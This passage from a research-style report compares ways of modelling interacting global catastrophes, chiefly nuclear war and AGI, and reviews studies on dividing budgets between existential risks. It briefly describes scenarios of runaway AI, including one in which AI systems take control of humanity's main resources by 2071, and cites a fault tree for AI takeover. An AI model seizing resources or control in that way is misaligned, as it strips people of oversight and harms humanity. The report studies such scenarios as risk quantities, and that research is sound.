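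A war is a bad way to delay AGI. If a negotiated pause lowered the AGI risk from 20% to 5%, the future would be worth 0.95, and the pause would not kill anyone. After a war that achieved the same reduction with 95% recovery, the future would be worth 0.90. Governments may fail to agree on a pause, but a war would not reliably lower the risk either, since it could just as easily make AGI more dangerous.

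Some objections to supporting a catastrophe for its long-term benefits would hold even if the numbers were certain. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that nobody should support catastrophes, even if they improved the far future, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. It recommends looking for improvements that everyone can accept. Many moral theories go further and forbid killing people as a means to a better outcome, however large the benefit. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, argues that its case for the far future also holds under any plausible theory of this sort. But such a theory can give the far future great weight in choosing among permissible actions and still forbid mass killing.

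Governments may have to decide whether to risk causing a war, which differs from accepting some risk of one. OscarD gives the example of aggressively sabotaging a rival's AGI project, which could buy time for safety work but might lead to escalation. Suppose that sabotage lowers *d* from 20% to 15% and adds a 10% chance of nuclear war, with r = 0.6. If *d′* is 0.05, the expected future improves from 0.80 to 0.82. If *d′* is 0.4, it barely changes from 0.80, and the government has taken a 10% chance of killing billions of people for almost no long-term gain.

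## Ways to model catastrophes in one shared world

The formulas so far cover one war and one AGI. A model that also includes pandemics, second wars and partial recoveries has to keep track of what has already happened. Engineers and statisticians have standard methods for this, though hardly anyone has applied them to nuclear war and AGI together. Researchers who study global catastrophes have proposed their own frameworks, most of which contain few numbers or none.

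### A single simulated timeline

The most direct way to model all catastrophes in one world is to simulate that world's history thousands of times and count the outcomes. In each run, a program draws a date for every event and processes the events in order. After each event, it updates the dates, probabilities and harms of those still to come. Denkenberger and colleagues also used random sampling, but they sampled the inputs of two separate equations rather than whole histories.

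For nuclear war and AGI over 100 years, the program could look like this:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    agi_risk = 20%
    calendar = war: random date, at 0.6% a year
               AGI: year 25
    while the calendar has an event before year 100:
        take the earliest event off the calendar
        if it is the war:
            count a war
            with probability 5%:
                count a permanent collapse
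                end this history
            move AGI 30 years later
            agi_risk = 30%
        if it is AGI:
            with probability agi_risk:
                count an AGI catastrophe
            end this history
```

A history ends when AGI arrives because the example assumes that AGI either destroys civilisation or keeps the peace. The example also fixes the date of AGI's arrival, which makes the results easy to check by hand. A real model would draw that date from a forecast.

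| | Separate submodels | One timeline, 30-year delay | One timeline, 80-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 45.1% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Permanent collapse after a war | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AGI catastrophe | 20.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Either existential catastrophe | 21.8% | 21.9% | 17.9% |

The separate submodels give almost the same total as the timeline with a 30-year delay, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The submodels count collapses from wars that AGI would have prevented, and they leave out the extra danger of AGI built after a war. If the delay is 80 years, AGI falls outside the period, and the submodels' total is almost four percentage points too high.

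Preclusion and common causes are both simple to represent here. For preclusion, the program deletes the later event or moves it past the end of the period. For a common cause, the program first draws the state of relations between the great powers, then uses it to set both the hazard rate for war and the AGI risk. If a war changes a hazard rate, for example by doubling the rate for pandemics, the program discards the old pandemic date and draws a new one, starting from the year of the war.

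The dates must come from isolated probabilities, which, by Tsiatis's theorem, not even perfect data on first events would supply.

The simulation's accuracy depends on its rules, and both the 30-year delay and the 30% risk are guesses. It also handles very rare events badly. An asteroid three kilometres across hits Earth about once in ten million years, so 100,000 simulated centuries would contain about one such impact, far too few to show what usually follows.

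### Moving between states of civilisation

A multi-state model, also called a Markov model, lists the conditions the world can be in and gives a rate for each move between them, instead of following a calendar. The three outcomes that Baum and Barrett describe after a catastrophe (extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery) can serve as states. In the invented example below, AGI arrives at a rate of 4% a year in any industrial civilisation. It goes badly 20% of the time in today's civilisation and 30% in one rebuilt after a collapse.

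| From | To collapse | To rebuilt civilisation | To permanent loss | To safe AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's civilisation | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Collapsed civilisation | – | 2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Rebuilt civilisation | 0.6% | – | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The zero in the second row is the preclusion, since nobody builds AGI in a collapsed civilisation. Permanent loss and safe AGI are final. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the chances of eventually ending in permanent loss from today's, a collapsed and a rebuilt civilisation. Each is an average over the possible next moves, weighted by their rates:

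x = (0.8 + 0.6y) ÷ 4.6

y = (0.1 + 2z) ÷ 2.1

z = (1.2 + 0.6y) ÷ 4.6

The solution is x = 21.8%, y = 33.8% and z = 30.5%. A collapse therefore raises the chance of permanent loss from 21.8% to 33.8%. The calculation accounts for repeated collapses and recoveries without random sampling.

The drawback is that the next move can depend only on the current state. Without a separate state for a rebuilt civilisation, the model would treat people who had lived through a collapse the same as people who had not, and the calculated chance of loss after a collapse would be 24.3% instead of 33.8%. Every other feature of the past that matters, such as whether a war or a pandemic caused the collapse, also needs its own states.

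Constant rates can also make early recovery implausibly likely after a true collapse. At a recovery rate of 2% a year, recovery takes 50 years on average but has an 18% chance of happening within the first ten. Modellers can reduce that chance by dividing the collapse into stages that survivors have to pass through, such as famine, subsistence farming and early industry. But with enough added states, a reader can no longer check the model on one page, which is its main advantage over the simulation.

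### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts from one event, such as a war, and branches on what could happen next, such as whether the war leads to a collapse, whether the survivors build AGI in time, and whether that AGI goes badly. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The earlier calculation for a war that delays AGI was a small event tree. If one catastrophe precludes another, the tree has no branch for the second after the first. Because each path puts events in order, the tree can give AGI a different risk before and after a war, but it grows very quickly as events are added.

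A fault tree, like Baum and Barrett's for an AI takeover, works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a recent method that works in both directions, from an AI system's capabilities to harms and from harms back to capabilities. The method borrows from aerospace and nuclear safety, and its "propagation operators" represent how a risk can grow by accumulating, through deliberate attack, or by spreading through society. To represent preclusion, the method would also need an operator that reduces risk.

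A Bayesian network is more compact than a tree. It has one node for each uncertain fact, and an arrow from one node to another if the first affects the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The smallest useful network for this subject has three nodes: great-power relations, nuclear war and AGI catastrophe. Relations affect the other two, and war affects AGI catastrophe.

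Suppose, as in the earlier example of hostile great powers, that relations are tense in half of all histories. The chance of war is 18% if they are tense and 2% if they are calm. Suppose also that only one in five wars leaves survivors who build AGI within the period, and that the danger of AGI itself doesn't change. The table for the third node is then:

| Great-power relations | Nuclear war | Chance of an AGI catastrophe |
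|---|---|---|
| Tense | No | 30% |
| Tense | Yes | 6% |
| Calm | No | 10% |
| Calm | Yes | 2% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an overall AGI risk of 17.8%. At least one of the two catastrophes happens in 27.2% of histories. Treating the 10% war risk and the 17.8% AGI risk as independent would instead give 26.0%.

The network can also model the earlier hotline example, in which a policy prevents every war but leaves relations as tense as before. To calculate the policy's effect, the modeller removes the arrow from relations to war, sets war to "no", and recalculates. The AGI risk would then be 20%, compared with 19.1% among histories that happen to have no war.

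This network needs seven probabilities: one for relations, two for war and four for the AGI catastrophe. Listing every combination of the three yes-or-no facts also takes seven, so here the network is no smaller than the list. A network needs fewer probabilities when some arrows are absent. With 20 nodes and at most three arrows into each, it needs no more than 160, compared with more than a million for the full list.

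A simple network does not represent time, and its arrows may not form a loop, so if war affects AGI in the model, AGI cannot also affect war. Modellers get around this by giving each decade its own copy of every node. War in the 2030s can then affect AGI in the 2040s, which can affect war in the 2050s. A network of 20 nodes needs 200 to cover a century this way.

### Whether large networks are too hard to compute

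Networks of that size raise a theoretical objection. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that determining whether a given fact in such a network has any chance of being true is "NP-hard". If a computer could always do this in a time that grows only moderately with the number of nodes, computers could also quickly solve a huge class of problems that most experts believe have no quick solution. That belief, the conjecture that P does not equal NP, remains unproven.

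Sceptics of longtermism can argue from this that people who want to prevent any sufficiently bad future event must be able to tell possible events from impossible ones, and that no efficient method does so for every network. On this view, researchers can still act on climate change, where data support the models, but should distrust expert estimates of extinction risk from AGI. They should also put less effort into forecasting and more into models they can compute and compare with data.

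Forecasters reply that nobody uses the networks that the theorem shows are hard to compute, since a model that was too hard to compute would never have produced a number. They care whether the small models people do use predict well, and complexity theory does little to answer that. They also see no need to separate possible events from impossible ones, because they can give every event some probability and concentrate on the likelier ones. The sceptic answers that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster would then justify almost any expense.

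Another reply compares catastrophes to elections. A forecaster can group countless detailed futures into a few outcomes, such as a win for one candidate or extinction by 2100, and give each a probability. Sceptics accept this for elections, where the mechanism is well understood, but doubt that anyone understands AGI nearly as well. This disagreement is about evidence and would remain even if every network were easy to compute.

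The theorem matters little for these models. A network with 20 yes-or-no nodes has about a million combinations, which a laptop can add up in seconds. Copying the nodes for ten decades gives about 10^60 combinations, too many to list, but random sampling can still estimate overall probabilities efficiently, whatever the network's shape. Sampling becomes slow only when the answer must be very precise, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples. If a margin of five percentage points takes one minute, a margin of a hundredth of a point takes about 174 days, and that precision is unnecessary when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three.

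Estimating probabilities given some observation, such as a war that has already happened, can be hard even with sampling. A method from 1997 does this efficiently if no combination of facts has a probability of exactly zero, but strict preclusion gives some combinations zero probability. Replacing the zero with a small positive number solves this and is usually more realistic, since some survivors might still build AGI.

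### Agent-based models

All the methods above need someone to supply the effect of a war on AGI. With an agent-based model, the modeller would instead try to calculate that effect by programming many simulated governments, companies and households with rules of behaviour and letting them respond to one another. Denkenberger and colleagues suggested such models as one way to connect their two submodels.

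Suppose a simulated nuclear war reduces harvests. Some governments ban food exports, prices rise, and importers such as Taiwan and South Korea spend their money and electricity on food. Chip factories lose workers and customers. A surviving power might then decide it needs military AI and take over the remaining factories. In some runs AGI arrives a few years late, and in others it never arrives. Both results come from the simulated events rather than from a number the modeller entered, so the spread of delays could replace the guess of 30 years in the timeline program.

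Modellers can test parts of such a model against past events. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) note in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that when countries restrict trade after food prices rise, prices usually rise further. A modeller could check whether the simulated governments reproduce past episodes of this kind.

The whole model can't be tested in the same way. There has never been a nuclear war between countries with large arsenals, and rules that fit ordinary food crises may not describe how governments act after losing their capitals. Several sets of rules could also fit the past equally well but give opposite results for what happens after a war. Trying every combination of 20 uncertain settings, with only three values for each, would take about 3.5 billion runs. Agent-based models are therefore more useful for finding ways a war could affect AI development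 than for estimating how likely each result is.

### Integrated assessment

Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment is a plan for organising the whole analysis. It started with four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much. Baum and Barrett then decided that listing each risk with its own remedies leaves out the connections, so they rewrote the questions to ask about "systems of risk" and "suites of actions".

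They describe two kinds of connection between remedies. Some actions reduce many risks at once. Spare capacity in supply chains would help people get through almost any disaster that does not kill everyone immediately, and local food stocks would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. Other actions lower one risk and raise another, as launching a very capable AI might. A model needs more accurate risk estimates for this second kind, because an error in either estimate can mean that an action expected to help does harm. It matters less whether nuclear war or a volcanic eruption is more likely when the same action helps against both.

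Evaluating suites of actions is much more work than evaluating single actions. Ten possible actions make 1,024 suites, and the benefit of a suite is not the sum of the benefits of its parts when two actions would prevent the same catastrophe. This also makes the knapsack problem harder, because the value of each action then depends on which others are chosen.

Only parts of this plan exist. Barrett and Baum published a fault tree for an AI takeover in 2017. The 2018 paper adds a cost-effectiveness formula and tables that match four groups of risks with remedies, but it has no model that joins the risks, or a total calculated from one. The paper describes the plan as a concept with some initial work. It says that ambiguous estimates for superintelligent AI make it harder to calculate the best set of actions, though the details of the actions ease some of the difficulty.

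### Frameworks for systemic risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues start from the world economy and society instead of a list of catastrophes. They argue that early work often confused risk with hazard. An asteroid is a hazard, but the number of people it kills also depends on how well food supplies, transport and government keep working.

Their framework has four components. Hazards are the events that start the damage. Vulnerability is how badly a given hazard would hurt the world. Amplification is how the damage grows, as when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost world trade billions of dollars. Latent risk is danger that stays dormant until the world changes, like the sudden warming that would follow if a collapse ended solar geoengineering.

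The paper borrows a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if any do fall, they all fall. Global trade similarly protects countries against small local shortages but exposes all of them to a large one. Tying the ladders together makes their failures strongly dependent, so a model that assumed independence would greatly underestimate the chance that all 100 fall together.

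Arnscheidt and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete causal model, and it produces no probabilities. It is also poorly suited to representing preclusion, because its components describe how the world creates or worsens danger, while the loss of chip factories in a war would remove a danger. A modeller could enter that loss as a change in the hazards, but would have to think of it without help from the framework.

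*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), a Stanford study led by Trond Undheim, describes five scenarios for the world up to 2075: a technology boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a world war. It translates them into changes in 19 indicators, such as GDP and trade. A "high" impact changes an indicator's annual growth rate by 50%, and a "medium" one by 30%.

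When the scenarios happen separately, growth mostly slows and the economy recovers within 25 years. When they happen together, the study assumes negative growth and little rebound. For a "monster" scenario that includes all five, it multiplies the damage by another 1.1 to 1.3, and the world shows no recovery by 2075.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the lack of recovery follows largely from the assumption of little rebound. The number of disasters needed for a path towards extinction also varies within the paper. It is three to five in the abstract, if the disasters interact modestly, and two or more in the conclusion. In the discussion, severe effects began only with five to seven disasters when two did just twice the damage of one. None of the scenarios reaches extinction, and the model does not count deaths.

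Some of the recoveries are also implausibly fast. In the world war scenario, nuclear winter cuts GDP to 80% below its 2025 level in 2070, but GDP is roughly back to its 2025 level by 2075, which would require growth of about 38% a year. The study based its recoveries on the Great Depression, when factories were idle but intact.

The scenarios have no probabilities, because the authors chose which disasters happen. No disaster in them prevents another. In the monster scenario, which is the worst, a world war in the 2050s cripples financial centres and military infrastructure, yet AI systems still take control of humanity's main resources by 2071. If the war had stopped AI development, the scenario would have contained one fewer disaster. The authors considered modelling the interactions between disasters but decided the results would be hard to interpret, and they thought a true simulation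 might need supercomputers that did not yet exist.

Newer work on AI risk is more careful about how the parts of a model combine. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single equation that multiplies capability, autonomy and other factors, because the factors matter differently on each path to disaster. They separate the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe from the chance of recovering from one, but note that the two are not independent, since both may require the same institutions and infrastructure. Their analysis covers only AI and gives no probability of extinction.

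### What researchers on natural hazards have catalogued

Earthquakes, floods and landslides have interacted many times in recorded history, so researchers can classify their interactions from actual cases. In *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, Gill and Malamud found 90 interactions among 21 natural hazards. They looked mainly for cases in which one hazard triggers another or makes it more likely, so their catalogue was not designed to find cases in which one hazard prevents another.

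Gill and Malamud's later paper, *Hazard interactions and interaction networks* (2016), distinguishes triggering, increased probability, and "catalysis/impedance", in which one process strengthens or weakens the link between two others. For example, a storm can stop a city fire from making buildings collapse. A nuclear war that weakened the link between AI research and an AGI catastrophe would fit this description, but the classification excludes war because it covers only natural hazards, accidents and human activities without malicious intent.

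Tilloy, Winter and colleagues (2019) also include mutual exclusion, or negative dependence, as a separate type of relationship between hazards, alongside independence, triggering, changed conditions and compound hazards. Their review, whose data they published as *Data for: A review of quantification methodologies for multi-hazard interrelationships*, found 19 methods for measuring these relationships. They sort the methods into stochastic methods, which describe hazards with probability distributions, empirical methods, which rely on observed patterns, and mechanistic methods, which model the physical process.

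The methods depend on records that do not exist for global catastrophes. Newswise describes a network model of cascading hazards that its developers calibrated on the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand, which set off many landslides. Nobody can calibrate a model of nuclear war and AGI this way. According to the same summary, assessments that ignore interactions underestimate risk, but this too applies to hazards that set each other off.

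Gill and Malamud also discuss a reason to leave some interactions out. A forecast of tsunamis over the next 50 years, if based on past records, needs no separate term for earthquakes, because the records already include the tsunamis that earthquakes caused. Over the next few hours, however, an earthquake greatly changes the chance of a tsunami. Long records give what this report calls the actual probability, and adding the trigger to it would count the same tsunamis twice. Similarly, a modeller who starts from a forecast of nuclear war "from any cause" and adds wars triggered by AI counts those wars twice.

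### How many numbers a full model needs

With *n* catastrophes, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, because the effect of war on AGI differs from the effect of AGI on war. Six catastrophes make 30 pairs. If each effect also depends on whether the earlier event was mild, moderate or severe, and on whether it happened one, ten or fifty years before, there are 270 cases.

A third catastrophe can change how two others interact, so considering only pairs is not enough. The table shows how many probabilities or rates each method needs for six catastrophes that can each happen at most once, if the modeller doesn't rule out any interactions in advance.

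| Method | How preclusion enters | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent submodels | Not at all | 6 |
| Simulated timeline with one rule per pair | A deleted or postponed event | 36 |
| Bayesian network without dates | A low or zero entry in a table | 63 |
| Multi-state model | A move with a rate of zero | 192 |
| Event tree with every order | A missing branch | 1,956 |

The multi-state model needs 192 rates because it has 64 states, one for each set of catastrophes that may already have happened. The event tree needs ten times as many rates because it also distinguishes the order in which the catastrophes happened.

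Identifying how even pairs of hazards interact is slow, even when there is plenty of evidence. Gill and Malamud reviewed a wide range of journal articles and other reports to identify their 90 interactions, and Tilloy and colleagues list 70 references on such relationships in their database. But 90 is only about a fifth of the 441 possible combinations of 21 hazards, including each hazard with itself. If global catastrophes are similar, most of the possible interactions between them are absent or too weak to matter.

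Simple arithmetic can rule out some arrows. By the triggering formula, an earlier catastrophe with probability *p* changes the overall probability of a later one by at most *p*. A three-kilometre asteroid has about a 0.001% chance of hitting Earth in a century, so even if an impact always caused a nuclear war, it would add at most about 0.001 percentage points to the risk of war. A modeller of total risk can therefore drop all the arrows that start from asteroids of this size and focus on those from war, pandemics and AI.

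### Conditional forecasts or bounds

The usual proposal for the remaining arrows is to ask experts. Arnscheidt and colleagues also think structured questioning of experts may help where people can't agree on the likelihoods. In a survey, experts would estimate the chance of an AGI catastrophe this century, first assuming a nuclear war happens before 2040 and then assuming it doesn't.

An expert's conditional and overall estimates can be checked for consistency. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of war, an AGI risk of 5% after a war and 25% without one, and an overall AGI risk of 18%. The first three estimates imply an overall risk of 10% × 5% + 90% × 25% = 23%, so at least one of the four is wrong. Asking only about each catastrophe separately would not reveal this inconsistency.

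Accuracy is harder to check. If no nuclear war happens before 2040, nobody will find out whether the 5% was a good estimate, so forecasters cannot learn from their mistakes. The correct answer also depends on the wording. In the three-node network, it was 19.1% for "if no war happens" and 20% for "if something prevents every war", because only the first wording selects histories that are calmer than average. The survey would also have to specify the size of the war, because a war between India and Pakistan would affect AI very differently from one between the United States and China.

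The alternative is to leave the unknown number open and calculate how much it could matter. In the timeline example, there is an 86.1% chance that AGI arrives in year 25 without a war, and it then has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. This contributes 17.2 percentage points whatever happens after a war. A war comes first in the other 13.9% of histories. If *w* is the chance that a history with such a war ends in an existential catastrophe of either kind within the century, then

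total risk = 17.2% + 13.9% × w

Since *w* lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between 17.2% and 31.1%. If the other inputs hold, no study of chip factories, soot or survivors' values could move the total outside that range. If experts agreed that *w* is between 10% and 50%, the total would lie between 18.6% and 24.2%.

Bounds also show when a detailed model is worth building. If AGI is five years away, a war comes first in about 3% of histories, so the total lies between 19.4% and 22.4% even if we know nothing about the aftermath. The uncertainty in the 20% itself is far larger than that range. If AGI is 50 years away, a war comes first in 26% of histories, and better estimates of *w* could change the total a great deal.

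## How interaction changes which risk to reduce

To decide where to spend money, a donor needs to know how much each programme would lower the total risk, which can't be worked out from even a perfect estimate of that total. The reduction from each programme depends on the other catastrophes, even when they all occur independently.

### What one percentage point is worth

If two independent existential catastrophes have probabilities *p* and *q*, humanity survives both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Lowering *p* by a small amount *x* raises that probability by x(1 − q), because preventing the first catastrophe doesn't save humanity if the second happens. The same is true if each catastrophe precludes the other, as long as *p* and *q* are isolated probabilities and the timing is independent.

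If two catastrophes have risks of 1% and 2%, reducing the first risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.98 points, and reducing the second by one point raises it by 0.99, a difference a donor can ignore. If the risks are 50% and 90%, humanity has only a 5% chance of surviving. Reducing the 50% risk by one point raises that chance by 0.1 points, while reducing the 90% risk by one point raises it by 0.5. If both reductions cost the same, money spent on the larger risk raises the chance of survival five times as much.

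When risks are high, two programmes can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Eliminating only the 50% risk would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 10%, and eliminating only the 90% risk would raise it to 50%. These gains add up to 50 percentage points, but eliminating both risks would gain 95, so a donor who judged each programme separately would undervalue the pair.

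If the catastrophes are not independent, the gain from eliminating one also depends on how often they coincide. The table shows how much the chance of at least one catastrophe falls when a donor eliminates one of two catastrophes with actual probabilities of 10% and 20%.

| How often both happen | Eliminating the 10% risk | Eliminating the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 points | 20 points |
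| As often as independence implies | 8 points | 18 points |
| As often as possible | 0 points | 10 points |

These figures assume that removing one catastrophe leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Under preclusion or triggering it does not, and the results can then be strange. In the earlier example of a war that delays AGI, one war in ten is an existential catastrophe, the other nine push AGI beyond the end of the period, and AGI carries a 20% risk. If *p* is the chance of war, the existential risk within the period is

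0.1p + 0.2(1 − p) = 20% − 0.1p

Every point of war risk that a peace programme removes would therefore raise the total by 0.1 points. This happens only because the model's period ends before the survivors build AGI. If the period is long enough for them to build it, and AGI is no more dangerous after a war, the total is 20% + 0.08p, and the peace programme lowers it. Independent submodels give the same coefficient of 0.08. Using a fixed period can therefore be a worse mistake than assuming independence when choosing between programmes.

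### How people divide a budget between risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget between several independent risks and tested whether people come close to it. In their model, humanity survives risk *i* with probability sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of survival without any spending, vᵢ is the amount spent, and aᵢ is the "addressability", the gain in survival probability per unit of money. The best division maximizes the product of these probabilities.

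A little more money for risk *i* multiplies the overall chance of survival by a factor that depends only on the ratio of sᵢ to aᵢ. The first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it has reached the next lowest, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios stay equal. In an invented example with three risks, the best division looks like this:

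| Risk | Survival without spending | Gain if it gets the whole budget | Ratio | Best share of the budget | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40 points | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 5 points | 18 | 0% | 90% |

The overall chance of survival rises from 7.2% to 22.5%. An equal three-way split would raise it to only 16.3%.

In the experiments, participants played the director of an organisation that had $100 million to spend on reducing three risks. The researchers prepared 120 problems and gave each participant six. The first experiment had 783 participants, all from the United States, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. The second had 797 in one condition and 492 in another, bringing the total across both experiments to 2,072.

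People spread the money too evenly. They were right to give more to addressable risks, those that money could reduce cheaply, but they paid too little attention to the initial chance of surviving each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple formula to people's choices and to the best choices. People gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it should have had, and the initial chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

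The second experiment tested whether a clearer description would help. One group read about each project's effect on the chance of avoiding a disaster rather than the chance of suffering one. The other group also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which contains the ratio they needed. Neither group did better. In the second group, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions, so the extra number seems to have confused people.

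Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that nobody has to compare individual projects. They acknowledge that the study's participants were members of the public rather than policymakers, and that the problems assumed the last dollar does as much good as the first.

The problems also involved very high risks, because the researchers drew the chances of survival from between 1% and 99%. In the study's illustration, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that real risks are far smaller. If each is at most 10%, the overall gain is close to the sum of the separate reductions, and a donor can simply fund whichever project removes the most risk per dollar.

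Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10% more than the same increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the increase is worth about 24% more. Elga added that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, a point Toby Ord also makes in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

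By Ord's estimates, the effect is small. His largest risk is the 10% from AI, so removing a percentage point of that risk is worth at most about 11% more than removing a point of any other. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the cost of removing a point of AI risk, which nobody knows even to within a factor of two. But the effect is large for someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of ending civilisation, because removing a point of that risk is then worth about ten times as much as removing a point from a risk of 1%.

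### Catastrophes that make people poorer

Economists have found another way that independent catastrophes interact. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a society that faces several kinds of disaster, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and severe climate change. Each kind can strike repeatedly, at random times but at a constant average rate. Every strike permanently removes a random share of what people consume.

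In these models, disasters arrive independently, so the only interdependence is economic. Disasters and the cost of preventing them both reduce consumption, and a loss hurts more when people are already poorer.

They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each would halve consumption. If there were only one, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. With the second also coming, society would give up 40% to avert the first, because people will be poorer and need the money more. It would give up 60% to avert both, less than the 80% that adding the two separate values would suggest.

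Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its benefit is worth 40%. But once society has paid to avert one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs, so the best policy is to avert only one.

For larger sets of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay *w* and cost *τ*, both shares of consumption, into units of welfare:

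B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The number *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and economists usually set it between 2 and 5. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ product of the (1 + K)s

Benefits add while costs multiply, so each further project needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost to be worthwhile. If society is certain to avert one catastrophe with benefit B₁, it should avert a second, with benefit B₂ and cost K₂, only if B₂ ÷ K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

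In one of their numerical examples, with *η* at 2, society would pay 50% of consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and doing so costs 33%. It would pay 37.5% to avert either of the other two, at a cost of 20% each. The formula gives these scores:

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
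| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society could carry out only one project, it should avert the first catastrophe. But the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone. A government that started with the best single project and kept adding the next best would avert the first and second and then stop, missing the best plan. In general, finding the best plan requires comparing every possible set of projects.

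Martin and Pindyck also try figures for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They call these figures speculative and largely illustrative. The benefit of averting each threat exceeds the cost. With *η* at 2, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With *η* at 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A high *η* gives more weight to rare but very severe losses, and climate catastrophe is the rarest of the seven.

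These results have little bearing on the choice between resilient foods and AGI safety research. Averting one of the seven threats costs between 1% and 4% of consumption forever, or at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide. Preparing resilient foods would have a one-time cost of $40 million to $80 million, far too little to make anyone noticeably poorer. The rule would matter for a policy such as a long worldwide halt to AI development, which might cost a substantial share of future income.

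In models where catastrophes only make people poorer, the threat of the others increases the value of averting any one of them, provided *η* is above 1, but in models where they can cause extinction, it reduces that value because humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit. A nuclear war could impoverish people or cause extinction, so a modeller has to decide how much of the harm is lost income and how much is the loss of humanity's whole future.

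### Risks that continue in later centuries

The survival formula covers a single period. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that if similar dangers return every century, they reduce the value of averting a catastrophe now by much more than they would in one period.

Suppose the chance of extinction from all causes is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by *x* therefore adds x/r centuries to humanity's expected survival. Each percentage point removed adds one century if *r* is 1%, but only five years if *r* is 20%.

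Thorstad applies this to an estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by a relative 1%, for example from 1% to 0.99%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, and did not allow for extinction from other causes. The table shows the cost of saving one year of life under one of their three estimates of biological risk.

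| What the programme does | Original estimate | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers biological risk in every century | – | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Lowers it in this century only | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. The original estimate is well below that benchmark. But with a total risk of 20% a century, close to Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, the programme costs at least 70 times the benchmark.

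Oddly, people who argue that humanity is in great danger may therefore be weakening their own case for reducing the risk. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but each success protects a shorter future. Harris, in *Summary*, an outline of another paper by Thorstad, puts the conclusion more mildly, saying that reducing severe risks is important but not overwhelmingly so. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, had already found a simple model in which the value of reducing risk is large but not overwhelming, and examined which further assumptions would make it vast.

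The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. On this view, often called the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually risky period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect to last roughly 10,000 more, and each percentage point of risk removed now would add an expected 100 centuries instead of five years.

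Thorstad accepts that this would make preventing extinction enormously valuable again, but doubts that the risk will fall so far. It would have to drop by several orders of magnitude and stay low through every later generation, any of which could undo the work of the others. Supporters of the hypothesis need a reason to expect such a drop, and safe AGI is one possibility.

The dispute matters less to a donor who has already decided to spend money on preventing extinction. A short future lowers the value of reducing nuclear risk by a percentage point and of reducing AGI risk by a percentage point by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, although how both compare with malaria nets does change.

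### Foods and AGI safety in one shared world

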